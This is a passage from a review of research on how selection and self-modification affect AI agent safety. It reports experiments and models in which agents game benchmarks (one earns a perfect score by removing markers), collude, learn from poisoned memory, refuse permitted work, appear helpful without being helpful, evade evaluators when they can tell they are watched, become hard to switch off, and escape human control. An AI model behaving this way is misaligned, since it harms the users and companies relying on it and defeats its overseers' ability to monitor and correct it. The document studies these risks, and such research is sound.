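If each attempt had independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, all three would have refused 4.8 per cent of the time. The drop is about what one would expect if the final step almost always selected an answer over a refusal. This is only a rough comparison, because attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. Making three attempts helps with ordinary programming because one good answer is enough, but it also gives the model three chances to comply with a harmful request.

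Shao and colleagues also gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for the first task might be unsafe in the second. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. They give the figure as "over 76%" in their introduction, but 76 per cent is the result for the worst model. An agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made it insecure too, so the average does not show how much reuse contributed to the unsafe outcomes.

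Chen and colleagues suggest a general reason for such results. A good score is evidence that an update was useful where it was tested, but the update may also affect the agent's behaviour in situations the test left out. They describe this as a possible mechanism of drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety necessarily conflict.

### Drift with and without an attacker

Attackers can also make an agent less safe. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that an attack on an ordinary agent may end with the session, whereas a self-modifying agent can write the attacker's instructions into its memory, tools or weights. They call one resulting effect "Lamarckian propagation" because later versions inherit weaknesses that earlier ones acquired.

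One of Shao and colleagues' experiments measured how well agents detect an attack, so it provides no evidence that selection makes them unsafe. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28 per cent of the time, and 69.0 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to check for safety first.

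The other experiments are harder to classify because the thing that changes an agent can differ from the thing that later triggers harm.

| Experiment | What changed the agent | What triggers the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory | Ordinary programming work | A user asks for harmful code |
| Optimised workflow | Selection for better programming | A user asks for harmful code |
| Tool reuse | A tool written for a harmless task | A later task with different security or privacy needs |
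| Service agent giving refunds | A customer's high rating | Ordinary requests from customers |
| Tools from outside | Malicious code that someone planted | The planted code |

In the refund experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with no attacker at either stage, and tested the agent every ten rounds. The agent stayed safe until round 50 but was much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings. Feedback from one satisfied customer had changed how the agent treated others, at the company's expense.

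In a related test, the researchers wrote 40 such histories themselves. Seven models gave unsafe responses 71.8 per cent of the time on average with these histories in memory, and never without memory. The result shows how strongly a bad history can affect an agent, but not how often agents acquire such a history, because the researchers designed them.

A company can defend against an attacker by inspecting the system's inputs. In the refund case, all the inputs were genuine, so the company would have to inspect what the agent had concluded from them.

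### The alignment tipping process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that rewards received after deployment can push an agent past a point where it abandons the behaviour it learned in training. In their first experiment, agents solved easy mathematics problems and then hard ones. An agent lost 0.7 points if it wrote code to help and 0.2 if it reasoned without code. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

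A record of earlier choices and rewards stayed in the agent's context. Two of the four models had extra training to encourage tool use. One was trained with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, which rewards successful attempts. The table shows results on the hard problems before any experience and after five rounds.

| Model | Tool use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
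| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The change probably lowered the agents' scores, although Han and colleagues describe it as a drift towards self-interested strategies. Writing code carries an extra penalty of 0.5 points, so on a hard problem it increases the expected score whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the GRPO model, tool use fell by 40 percentage points and accuracy by 14. If the first caused the second, using the tool raised the chance of a correct answer by about 35 percentage points. A better description is that the agents learned to avoid the tool on easy problems, where it was seldom worth the penalty, and kept avoiding it on problems where this lowered their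 scores.

Some of the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, which would mean the untrained Qwen model solved only seven fewer. The decline in tool use is much clearer.

No version of the agent was copied or discarded in this experiment, and the weights did not change. The result is therefore evidence about learning from an unrepresentative set of tasks rather than about selection. Selection could make the problem worse if somebody copied the agent's record into new agents because the agent had done well on easy problems.

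### Same candidates, different selection rules

To isolate the effect of selection, an experimenter has to apply different selection rules to the same candidates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* with programs that must not act without permission.

In one of their examples, a program checks for permission before every protected action. A more efficient version stores the result and checks again only when the permission's version number changes. Both pass all the tests. The service then starts letting people delegate permissions, so someone further up the chain can withdraw a permission without changing its version number. The more efficient version keeps acting on withdrawn permissions, while the original still works correctly.

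Three language models edited programs of this kind in 72 separate histories, with full testing from the start. After four generations, the researchers introduced a permission rule that no earlier test had covered. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were now unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the original programs.

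The histories then continued to generation 10 under four selection rules. The rules differed in whether a program had to pass the current tests, or only have passed the old ones, before the system could edit it further or use it.

| Test for the program being edited | Test for the program in use | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Fully correct, of 72 | Unsafe on separately written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
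| Old | Old | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 72 | 0 |

At the first choice after the change, the rules for putting a program to use were applied to the same parents and proposals, so the immediate difference came entirely from the choice. Checking only the program being edited did not change how many unsafe programs were in use at the end.

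A second set of 48 histories used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of them, the old scores kept the same unsafe program at the top through 100 rounds of editing, although each of those archives contained a correct program. When the researchers ranked the same archives by the current tests, they got a correct program every time, though six of the 48 choices failed separately written tests.

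The Darwin Gödel Machine stores each agent's score when the agent enters the archive. This is harmless while the benchmark and the world stay the same. If either changes, a stored score can favour a lineage for being good at something that no longer matters, much as the majority in Lo and Zhao's model had behaviour suited to the old environment.

Even up-to-date tests do not help if a program stays in use after failing them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had failed and had a model propose two repairs for each. Both repairs failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rule that keeps the current program when no repair passes left all 14 unsafe programs running, while a rule that restores the original program made all 14 cases safe. Because the original was known to be correct, these outcomes follow from the rules, and the useful finding is how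 often both repairs failed.

The starting point for repairs also mattered. Of 42 programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of edits to the failed versions. When three weaker models edited the original programs instead, with the same tests and information about failures, only one was still unsafe.

Self-improvement still brought benefits under these controls. In a larger experiment, two methods that combined full testing with safe selection ended with entirely correct programs that cost on average over 43 per cent less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing.

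The experiments assume a correct original program and tests that reflect the new rules as soon as they take effect. A real company may not know that a rule has changed until something goes wrong. Here, too, unsafe programs survived because of how the system chose among candidates, and the researchers could fix the selection method without changing the models that wrote the code.

### Can safe agents form an unsafe group?

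Han and colleagues' second experiment tested whether bad behaviour spreads among agents. In each of three rounds, eight copies of a language model chose whether to collude. Each colluder lost a fifth of its capital if too few agents colluded and, in one version of the game, gained a fifth if enough did. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and earned.

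When collusion needed four agents, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO. These percentages fit 43, 32 and 20 choices out of 56, so the samples may be small. Collusion increased over the rounds when it needed only two or four agents, but early failures discouraged it when it needed six or eight.

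The payoffs suggest why training gave limited protection. With a threshold of four, an agent gains on average from colluding if the chance that at least three of the other seven will collude is above 50 per cent. If agents decide independently, the chance is that high when each colludes more than about 36 per cent of the time. The best-trained group started almost exactly at that rate, and the others started above it.

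The experiment measured how agents that were only partly safe individually became less safe together. Even in the best-trained group, more than a third of the first choices were to collude. If no agent had ever colluded, the agents would have had no successful collusion to imitate.

It remains a conjecture that agents which almost never misbehave alone can become dangerous as a group, but it is more plausible when the payoffs reward collusion by only a few agents. Suppose each of eight agents colludes in 5 per cent of rounds, independently of the others. At least two would collude in about 6 per cent of rounds, but at least four would do so only about once in 2,700 rounds. If two colluders are enough to succeed, the group would soon have a success to copy, but if four are needed, it could run for a long time without one. Tests of single agents cannot reveal this difference, which depends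 on the size of the group and the payoffs. Real agents may also act less independently, especially if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

### The self-evolution trilemma

The self-evolution trilemma is the more general claim that a group of agents cannot simultaneously evolve continuously, stay isolated from people and keep its safety unchanged.

A short derivation shows what the claim depends on. Let $V$ stand for what people consider safe, and $A_t$ for the combined state of the agents at time $t$. Isolation means that each state depends only on the previous one and on chance events unrelated to $V$. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

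$$I(V;A_{t+1})\le I(V;A_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much the agents' state reveals about $V$. It is like copying a document from the last copy without access to the original. Errors can build up, and nothing in the process can restore what the copies have lost.

The inequality allows the information to stay constant, so the trilemma depends on a further assumption that continuous evolution keeps destroying some of it. That assumption may be reasonable when agents train repeatedly on their own output, but it fails if the group keeps an exact copy of its rules in a file that no agent can change. Keeping information about safety also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because agents can know a rule and break it.

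A protected file goes out of date if $V$ changes. This happened to the original tests in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments when the permission rules changed, and only new information from outside could solve the problem. Isolation is therefore riskiest when human standards or the conditions of use are changing. The trilemma gives no rate of decline, so we cannot tell from it whether a group would become unsafe in days or decades.

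### Survival without inheritance

In Emergence World, a company's simulation from 2026, agents adapt to events and must earn energy to stay alive, but they inherit nothing, so their contest for survival differs from evolution. Deaths can change the make-up of the group, for example when all the reckless agents die and the cautious ones remain, but a survivor's useful habits cannot spread through its offspring.

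If most agents became more aggressive in such a world, the cause could be learning, imitation or the deaths of peaceful agents. Tracking each agent separately would help distinguish these causes. The simulation is weak evidence about how often agents break rules under pressure to survive, because the published results come from the company itself and press accounts give inconsistent counts of what happened.

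## Models of what selection does to rule-keeping

The agents in Emergence World inherited nothing, so the simulation cannot show whether rule-keeping would last through many generations of copying. Three mathematical models address this question. One is the growth model that Lo and Zhao used to compare learning with fixed behaviour, and the other two extend it. All three come from preprints by one research group, dated November 2026. They share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

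### Learning towards the wrong target

In Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5, an evaluator picks among an agent's variants using a misspecified target, $\tilde p$, instead of the true optimum, $p_{\text{new}}$. Search and learning both move the agents towards $\tilde p$, but the real environment still determines which agents reproduce. A small lineage has had the right behaviour from the start.

The agents improve by the evaluator's measure as fast as they would with a correct target, and faster with more search. But their real growth regret settles at $\mathcal{R}_{p_{\text{new}}}(\tilde p)$. The population recovers only because the right lineage slowly outgrows them. In the long run, the population's regret shrinks at a rate of $2\mathcal{R}_{p_{\text{new}}}(\tilde p)$, however much the agents search.

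The following example does not appear in the paper. Let the true optimum be 0.60 and the target 0.55, and let the right lineage begin as one individual in 10,000. The other agents start at 0.40. With one variant per generation they close nine tenths of the gap to the target in about six generations, and with ten variants in about four. Their loss of log growth falls from 0.081 to about 0.005 per generation, so even the wrong target helps them a great deal. Replacing them takes far longer. The right lineage typically reaches half the population after about

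$$\frac{\log 9{,}999}{\mathcal{R}_{0.6}(0.55)}\approx\frac{9.21}{0.0051}\approx 1{,}800\ \text{generations}.$$

Smaller errors last longer because the right lineage's growth advantage is roughly proportional to the square of the error. An error would last about 460 generations with a target of 0.50 and about 44,000 with a target of 0.59.

This correction depends on the real environment determining which agents reproduce. Suppose instead that designers use the same wrong score, which rewards action $a$ in 55 per cent of generations, to decide which agents to copy. The lineage at 0.55 is now the best adapted, and the right lineage's odds against it fall by about half a per cent per generation, halving roughly every 135 generations. A developer who uses one benchmark both to guide improvements and to choose which versions to keep is in this position. This happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine,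 where an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers.

### Doing the task or keeping the rule

In the second model, from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), agents sometimes have to choose between completing a task and keeping a rule of conduct. For example, a user may ask an assistant to send a document to someone who has no right to see it.

The choice between doing the task and keeping the rule works like the choice between nesting on a hill and nesting in a valley in the basic growth model. All copies of the agent face the same situation in each generation. Copies that take the action the environment rewards in that generation have $m$ successors each, and the rest have none. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in 20 per cent.

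As before, the fastest-growing lineage matches these frequencies, so 80 per cent of its copies do the task and 20 per cent keep the rule. If each successful copy has two successors, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent a generation in the long run, while a lineage that always does the task dies out after five generations on average. Yet a copy in the mixed lineage succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 per cent for one that always does the task.

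This is only mildly encouraging for rule-keeping, since four fifths of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage break the rule. Selection favours keeping a rule exactly as often as the environment rewards doing so, so it favours never breaking the rule only where people never reward the task.

### Softer penalties and separate risks

Even the mixed lineage's advantage depends on every unsuccessful copy leaving no successors. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much. Suppose that when the environment rewards the rule, a copy that did the task still has a fraction $y$ of the usual successors. If a fraction $f$ of copies do the task, the lineage's growth rate is

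$$0.8\log(mf)+0.2\log\bigl(m(1-f+yf)\bigr).$$

If rule-breakers keep at least a fifth of their successors ($y \ge 0.2$), growth keeps rising until $f=1$, so the lineage that always does the task grows fastest instead of inevitably dying out.

Letting copies that refuse a task keep some of their successors has the opposite effect. If they keep a fraction $y$ of their successors when the environment rewards the task, never doing the task is best as long as the environment rewards it in no more than a fraction $y$ of generations. Brennan and colleagues also find such a threshold. How well rules survive selection therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake reduces the number of successors, as well as how often the environment rewards each action.

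The mixture also depends on shared risk, as in the basic model. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if copies in the 80/20 environment share the risk only half the time, the best lineage has 88 per cent of its copies do the task. Their example of separate risk is a customer judging its own copy, so a product that each customer judges separately would be under more pressure to break the rule than the main example suggests.

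Mixing also protects a lineage only if, within a generation, some copies of the model keep the rule while others break it. If all copies make the same choice in any one generation, doing the task with probability 0.8, the lineage survives each generation with probability 0.68. A lineage that always does the task survives each generation with probability 0.8.

### Three policies

The best mixture depends on the situation, and designers seldom know in advance what people will reward. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies in an environment with 144 equally common situations. The situations differ in how valuable the task is, $u_T$, and how serious it is to break the rule, $u_C$, each ranging from 0.25 to 3. When $u_C$ is below 2, people weigh the task against the rule, sometimes rewarding the task and sometimes the rule. When $u_C$ is 2 or more, they never reward the task.

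The first policy always does the task, which makes it the best possible policy in a "sandbox", a test or training environment that rewards only finished tasks. In this model, people reward keeping the rule in 61 per cent of generations, and among them the policy's lineage lasts about 1.6 generations on average. High performance in a sandbox is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will behave where rules matter.

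The second policy gives the task and the rule fixed weights, $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$. It does the task with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_T u_T-\theta_C u_C)}}.$$

The best weights for this environment are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. When $u_C$ is 2.5, so that people never reward breaking the rule, the policy still breaks it about 0.5 per cent of the time if the task is worth 1 and 29 per cent of the time if the task is worth 3. Above 3.4, it breaks the rule more often than it keeps it. A valuable enough task will always outweigh the rule unless the task weight, $\theta_T$, is zero. But with that weight at zero, the policy never does the task more than half the time and loses growth wherever people usually want it done.

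The third policy counts. If a situation has come up $n$ times and people have rewarded the task in $k$ of them, the policy does the task with probability

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work like imaginary past observations and set the agent's behaviour before it has any experience. With both set to 1, the agent starts by breaking the rule half the time, and after 139 experiences in which people never rewarded the task, it breaks the rule about 0.7 per cent of the time. The value of the task does not appear in the formula, so a more valuable task does not make a violation more likely. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

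| Policy | Behaviour where people never reward the task | Log growth lost per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Always breaks the rule | Unlimited, because the lineage dies out |
| Best fixed weights | Breaks it more as the task gains value | 0.074 |
| Learned, after 20,000 generations | Breaks it about 0.7% of the time | 0.005 |

The learner does better than the fixed weights only after about 1,260 generations, or nine experiences of each situation. In a situation it has never met, it still breaks the rule half the time. Brennan and colleagues also consider learners that treat a new situation like similar ones they already know. These can do much better if they recognise which situations are similar.

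The comparison understates how well fixed behaviour can do, because the second policy can use only one pair of weights. A script that never broke the rule when $u_C$ was 2 or more, and followed people's exact reward frequencies below that, would lose no growth. So the fixed policy fails because its formula is too simple for this environment, and the learner still does worse than an up-to-date script, as it did in the basic growth model.

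A population of scripts can match the learner without any of its members learning. If the scripts start out spread evenly across all probabilities of doing the task, their average is one half. After a generation that rewards the task, selection multiplies each script's share in proportion to its probability of doing the task, and the average rises to two thirds. The counting rule also moves from one half to two thirds after one rewarded task. Brennan and colleagues show that the two remain equal in later generations.

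### What later training undoes

A learner that people have taught to keep a rule can also learn to break it. Suppose it has met a situation $n_H$ times among people, who never rewarded the task, and then meets it $n$ times in a sandbox that always does. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, it now breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{1+n}{2+n_H+n}.$$

The table shows how many sandbox experiences it takes before the learner breaks the rule at least half the time, and how many before an evaluator who checks one decision per experience is more likely than not to have seen a violation. The last two rows describe a forgetful learner, which moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome and doesn't count its past experiences.

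| Memory | Earlier experiences among people | Until it breaks the rule half the time | Until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgetful | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgetful | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

With full memory, a hundred times as much experience among people ($n_H$) delays the reversal a hundredfold but delays the first violation only about ninefold. The chance of a violation on the $n$th sandbox experience is roughly $n/n_H$. Over the first $n$ experiences, these chances add up to about $n^2/(2n_H)$, so the number of experiences before the first violation tends to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n_H}$.

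The first violation comes sooner when many copies run. By the same formula, if 100 copies with 1,000 prior experiences all act each time, a first violation is likely by the fourth sandbox experience. A short test of a single copy could easily miss such a violation.

A learner that remembers everything also holds on to bad habits. If it starts with 100 sandbox experiences, it breaks the rule 99 per cent of the time and needs 100 experiences among people to bring that down to 50 per cent. A forgetful learner recovers within a few experiences and adapts better when people change their minds, but it behaves well only while it keeps returning to an environment that rewards the rule.

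### Learned rules and hard prohibitions

A designer can instead build the rule in, so that the agent never takes the forbidden action, whatever it experiences. A learner with a strong starting belief in the rule (a large $\beta$) falls between this agent and an open-minded learner.

Brennan and colleagues test these options with 100 copies over 139 experiences of one situation. If the rule is right, people never reward the task, and a single violation by any copy ends the deployment. If the rule is wrong, people reward the task 5 per cent of the time, and the deployment ends if no copy does the task on one of those occasions.

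| Agent | Expected violations per monitored copy if the rule is right | Deployment survives if the rule is right | Deployment survives if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded learner, $\beta=1$ | 4.5 | Less than 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong believer, $\beta=10{,}000$ | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Hard prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The strong believer does badly in both cases. It still has a small chance of breaking the rule, which adds up across 100 copies, and it learns too slowly to survive if the rule is wrong.

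On these figures, prohibition gives a better chance of survival than open-minded learning if the designer thinks the rule is more than about 48 per cent likely to be right. That break-even point would change with the number of copies and with how often people reward the forbidden action. Brennan and colleagues recommend prohibition wherever designers can be sure that people never reward the action, even if a violation would not end the deployment. They recommend learning where designers are less sure, unless a single violation would be fatal, in which case no design is safe under every possibility.

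The model probably makes a mistaken prohibition look more dangerous than it is, because nobody in it can repeal the rule. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents also cannot ask for clarification or refer a decision to a person. An agent that could do so might avoid many violations without giving up all the tasks it was right to do.

### Small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on the same 144 situations, because real AI systems do not keep a count for each one. The training ran for 20,000 generations with human rewards and then 3,000 in a sandbox. Each network took the task's value and the rule's seriousness as inputs and output its probability of doing the task.

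Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward, and others learned by reinforcement, which strengthened their own rewarded actions. Within each group, some networks trained only on the latest experience, while others also replayed experiences from their whole history. The table shows averages over five runs. The third column shows results for a task twice as valuable as any in training, in a situation where people never reward breaking the rule.

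| Learner | Log growth lost per generation before the sandbox | Rule-breaking for the very valuable task | Rule-breaking in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.0048 | 50% | 13% after 21 experiences |
| Prediction, whole history | 0.0011 | 9% | 12% after 21 experiences |
| Prediction, latest only | 0.13 | 8% | Over 97% after 3.5 experiences |
| Reinforcement, whole history | 1.1 | 69% | None |
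| Reinforcement, latest only | 1.3 | 83% | 100% after 10 experiences |

Replay made learned behaviour last, whichever way the network learned. The prediction network that replayed its whole history closely followed the counting rule and did much better in new situations. When the order was reversed, with 2,000 generations in the sandbox first, this network still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations among people. The prediction network without replay fell below that rate within about 30 generations.

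The reinforcement network with its whole history has one of the worst growth figures but the best record of rule-keeping in the sandbox. Reinforcement pushed it to always choose the action that was rewarded more often. In this model, that is ruinous where people reward both actions, but it is what a safety engineer would want where they never reward breaking the rule. Growth regret is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own. The network was still unreliable outside its training range, where it broke the rule for the very valuable task 69 per cent of the time.

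Brennan and colleagues also gave one prediction network an extra input that marked the situations where people never reward the task. With this input, the network broke the rule for the very valuable task 43 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent without it. Marking where a rule applies evidently does not guarantee that a network will extend the rule sensibly.

These experiments test how networks learn and forget. They do not show selection itself, because the growth figures come from applying the model's formula to the networks' outputs. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language model and say the link to real AI systems has not yet been established.

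### When selection favours helping people

In the first two models, the environment rewards rule-keeping directly. In the third, from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), AI systems benefit from good behaviour only if people respond to it. Each copy of an AI system either spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on serving people or spends everything on making more copies. Helpful copies therefore reproduce less in normal times.

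Occasionally, with probability $p$ per generation, a failure hits all copies of a lineage at once, for example because they share a fault in their weights or lose the same data centre. People then restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately people direct their support. Lineages may also be able to restore themselves. A copy gets $h_H$ successors from human restoration and can produce $h_A$ without help.

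If people give no rewards in normal times and $s$ is above one half, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful copies is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the protection that unhelpful copies get by mistake, and the third subtracts the lineage's ability to look after itself. The table applies the formula with a failure in 2 per cent of generations and a service that uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources.

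| Accuracy of human support, $s$ | Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |

Selection can therefore fail to favour any helpfulness even when AI systems depend on people. This happens in the third row, where the systems cannot recover without human help but too much support reaches unhelpful copies. If people support helpful and unhelpful copies equally, selection never favours helping, even if helping makes humanity richer and better able to support AI systems, because the unhelpful lineages share those benefits.

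The insurance also depends on failures being shared. Suppose each copy failed independently, people directed their support perfectly, and a copy had one successor after restoration and 1.5 in a normal generation. With the table's other figures, helping would add 0.02 to a copy's expected successors and subtract 0.147, so selection would favour never helping.

Rewarding copies in normal times is a simpler solution. If people give helpful copies enough extra resources to make up for those they use in helping, selection favours copies that always help. If people can tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones with 90 per cent accuracy, and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, the reward must be worth at least 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal output.

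### How the advantage disappears

AI lineages can replace human support with self-reliance. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can spend resources on helping people, who then restore it, or on becoming able to restore itself. Once self-reliance gives more protection for the same resources, selection eliminates helping altogether. The lineage still gives up some growth for protection, but people no longer benefit.

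If people can provide only a fixed amount of restoration, growth in the number of AI systems can have a similar effect without any new technology. Suppose support is perfectly accurate and self-restoration is worth 5 per cent of what people provide per copy. With the table's other figures, selection favours a population in which 15 per cent of copies are helpful. If the AI population quadruples, each copy receives a quarter of the human support it did before, self-restoration becomes worth 20 per cent of that support, and helpfulness almost disappears. The loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human support.

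Human support can also become less accurate. Checking which AI systems are helpful takes effort, but people who do not check may share the benefits. If the benefits are shared equally, selection among people favours those who do not check. If people who check keep some extra benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people check to make AI systems more helpful. This part of the model treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations. But a government or company could pay inspectors, so the free-rider problem seems more relevant than the reproductive mechanism.

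Selection may also favour some helpfulness, but less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI activity harms human population growth, and that its influence increases as AI systems outnumber people. In one set of simulations, people needed at least 32 per cent of copies to be helpful, and selection initially favoured a smaller share. A growing human population could raise that share by providing more restoration, but the AI population was growing too. All 1,000 simulated histories began with identical conditions, and the timing of random failures determined whether the helpful share passed 32 per cent within ten human generations. It did so in 52 per cent of them.

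In this model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population would leave them unable to recover from failures. This result and the more alarming ones depend on the assumed effects of AI on human population growth. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They add that the limit $p/c$ depends on what counts as an AI generation, so "20 per cent helpful" is meaningful only for a given cycle length.

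### When the environment rewards the wrong thing

The reward frequencies in the socialization model measure what people reward, which may differ from what they want. Brennan and colleagues assume that agents observe these rewards accurately and cannot manipulate them. The learner will match users' taste for flattery as closely as their good judgement.

Lo and Zhao examine evaluation errors in a simpler version of their model, without failures or rewards. People now penalise copies they judge unhelpful by giving them fewer successors. Each copy inherits one of four types: it helps, does not help, only appears to help, or reproduces beyond human control. Helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, appearing to help uses 15 per cent, and escaping control uses 20 per cent. The evaluators misjudge honest copies 10 per cent of the time and never detect copies that only appear to help.

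Helpful copies do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's successors. Openly unhelpful copies do better if the penalty is smaller, and copies that pretend to be helpful do better if it is larger. A large penalty does too much harm to the helpful copies that evaluators misjudge. With a 90 per cent penalty, helpful copies have 82 per cent of the maximum number of successors and pretenders have 85 per cent. A copy can pretend without intending to deceive, much as Ofria's digital organisms did when they passed their test.

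Better evaluation would do more than harsher punishment. By the same formulas, halving the error rate to 5 per cent removes the upper limit, so any penalty above about 11 per cent favours real helpfulness. This assumes that pretending still uses more resources than helping. If it used fewer, no penalty in the model would make helping the winning strategy.

Even a well-chosen penalty works only while people can enforce it. Suppose they lose that power and then support all copies equally, whether or not they help. If helping uses 5 per cent of a copy's resources and 50 AI generations pass in each human one, the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful copies falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within one human generation.

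The decline can be much slower if people keep directing some support to helpful copies. In three simulated cases of this kind, with 50 AI generations per human generation, the helpful share still averaged at least 87 per cent during the first human generation after the penalties ended. Selection favoured long-run shares of only 20, 38 and 48 per cent, but the populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to them. An evaluation soon after the penalties ended could therefore find mostly helpful AI systems while selection was already making them less common.

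## Whether deployed AI systems are evolving

The models of rule-keeping assume that AI systems form lineages, in which some copies have more successors than others. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how well this describes the systems that companies sell. The main participants accept that some kind of selection is happening, but dispute whether it is, or will become, the kind that made so many animals selfish.

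### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and private users will adapt general models to their different purposes. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. And some designs will spread further than others, as happened with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft built the replacement on the same technology as Chrome, a rival browser.

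These conditions imply only that the mix of systems will change. To predict the direction, Hendrycks adds that competition favours selfish behaviour. He means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also take profitable illegal actions that it expects to go undetected. Agents that are hard to switch off also have an advantage. A company will readily replace a simple tool, but it may keep an agent that runs half its daily operations, even if it has doubts about it.

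Hendrycks expects companies that keep careful human checks to lose business to those that drop them. One developer's safe system would then help little, because other developers' less scrupulous systems would displace it. As evidence, he points out that successful AI systems have become harder to understand. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used rules that people could read, while later systems taught themselves to play in ways that people cannot easily follow. This shows developers trading transparency for ability, but it isn't evidence that the systems became more selfish.

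How much an agent gains from breaking the law also depends on how people respond when they find out. The following rough calculation is not in Hendrycks's paper. Suppose the law-breaking lineage grows 5 per cent faster per generation than the law-abiding one, but people drop nine tenths of its copies each time they discover what it does. By the logic of the growth model, the law-abiding lineage wins in the long run if discoveries happen more often than about once in 47 generations.

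Hendrycks doubts that punishment would be enough. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, because people can behave well only while others are watching. Volkswagen's cars similarly passed emissions tests using software that changed how the engine ran during the test. People would seldom catch an agent that could tell when they were watching, so selection could still favor law-breaking. Hendrycks does not think this is certain, and says unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives it.

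### Why breeders might lose control

Müller and colleagues took up the argument in PNAS in April 2026. They think "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, may emerge soon. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release on the paper, describes dangers in both the breeder and the ecosystem scenario.

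Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits that do not affect their control over the animals. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at choosing its own mate. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, which could also help a system deceive people and escape their control.

A more capable model could also be easier to control, since it may follow complicated rules better or help its developers find faults. Refusals dropped when AFlow selected workflows for better programming, but this only weakly supports the worry, because the drop probably came from repeated attempts and not from greater intelligence.

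The ecosystem scenario does not require anyone to select for intelligence. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Systems that escape control need not be intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, is very simple but manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

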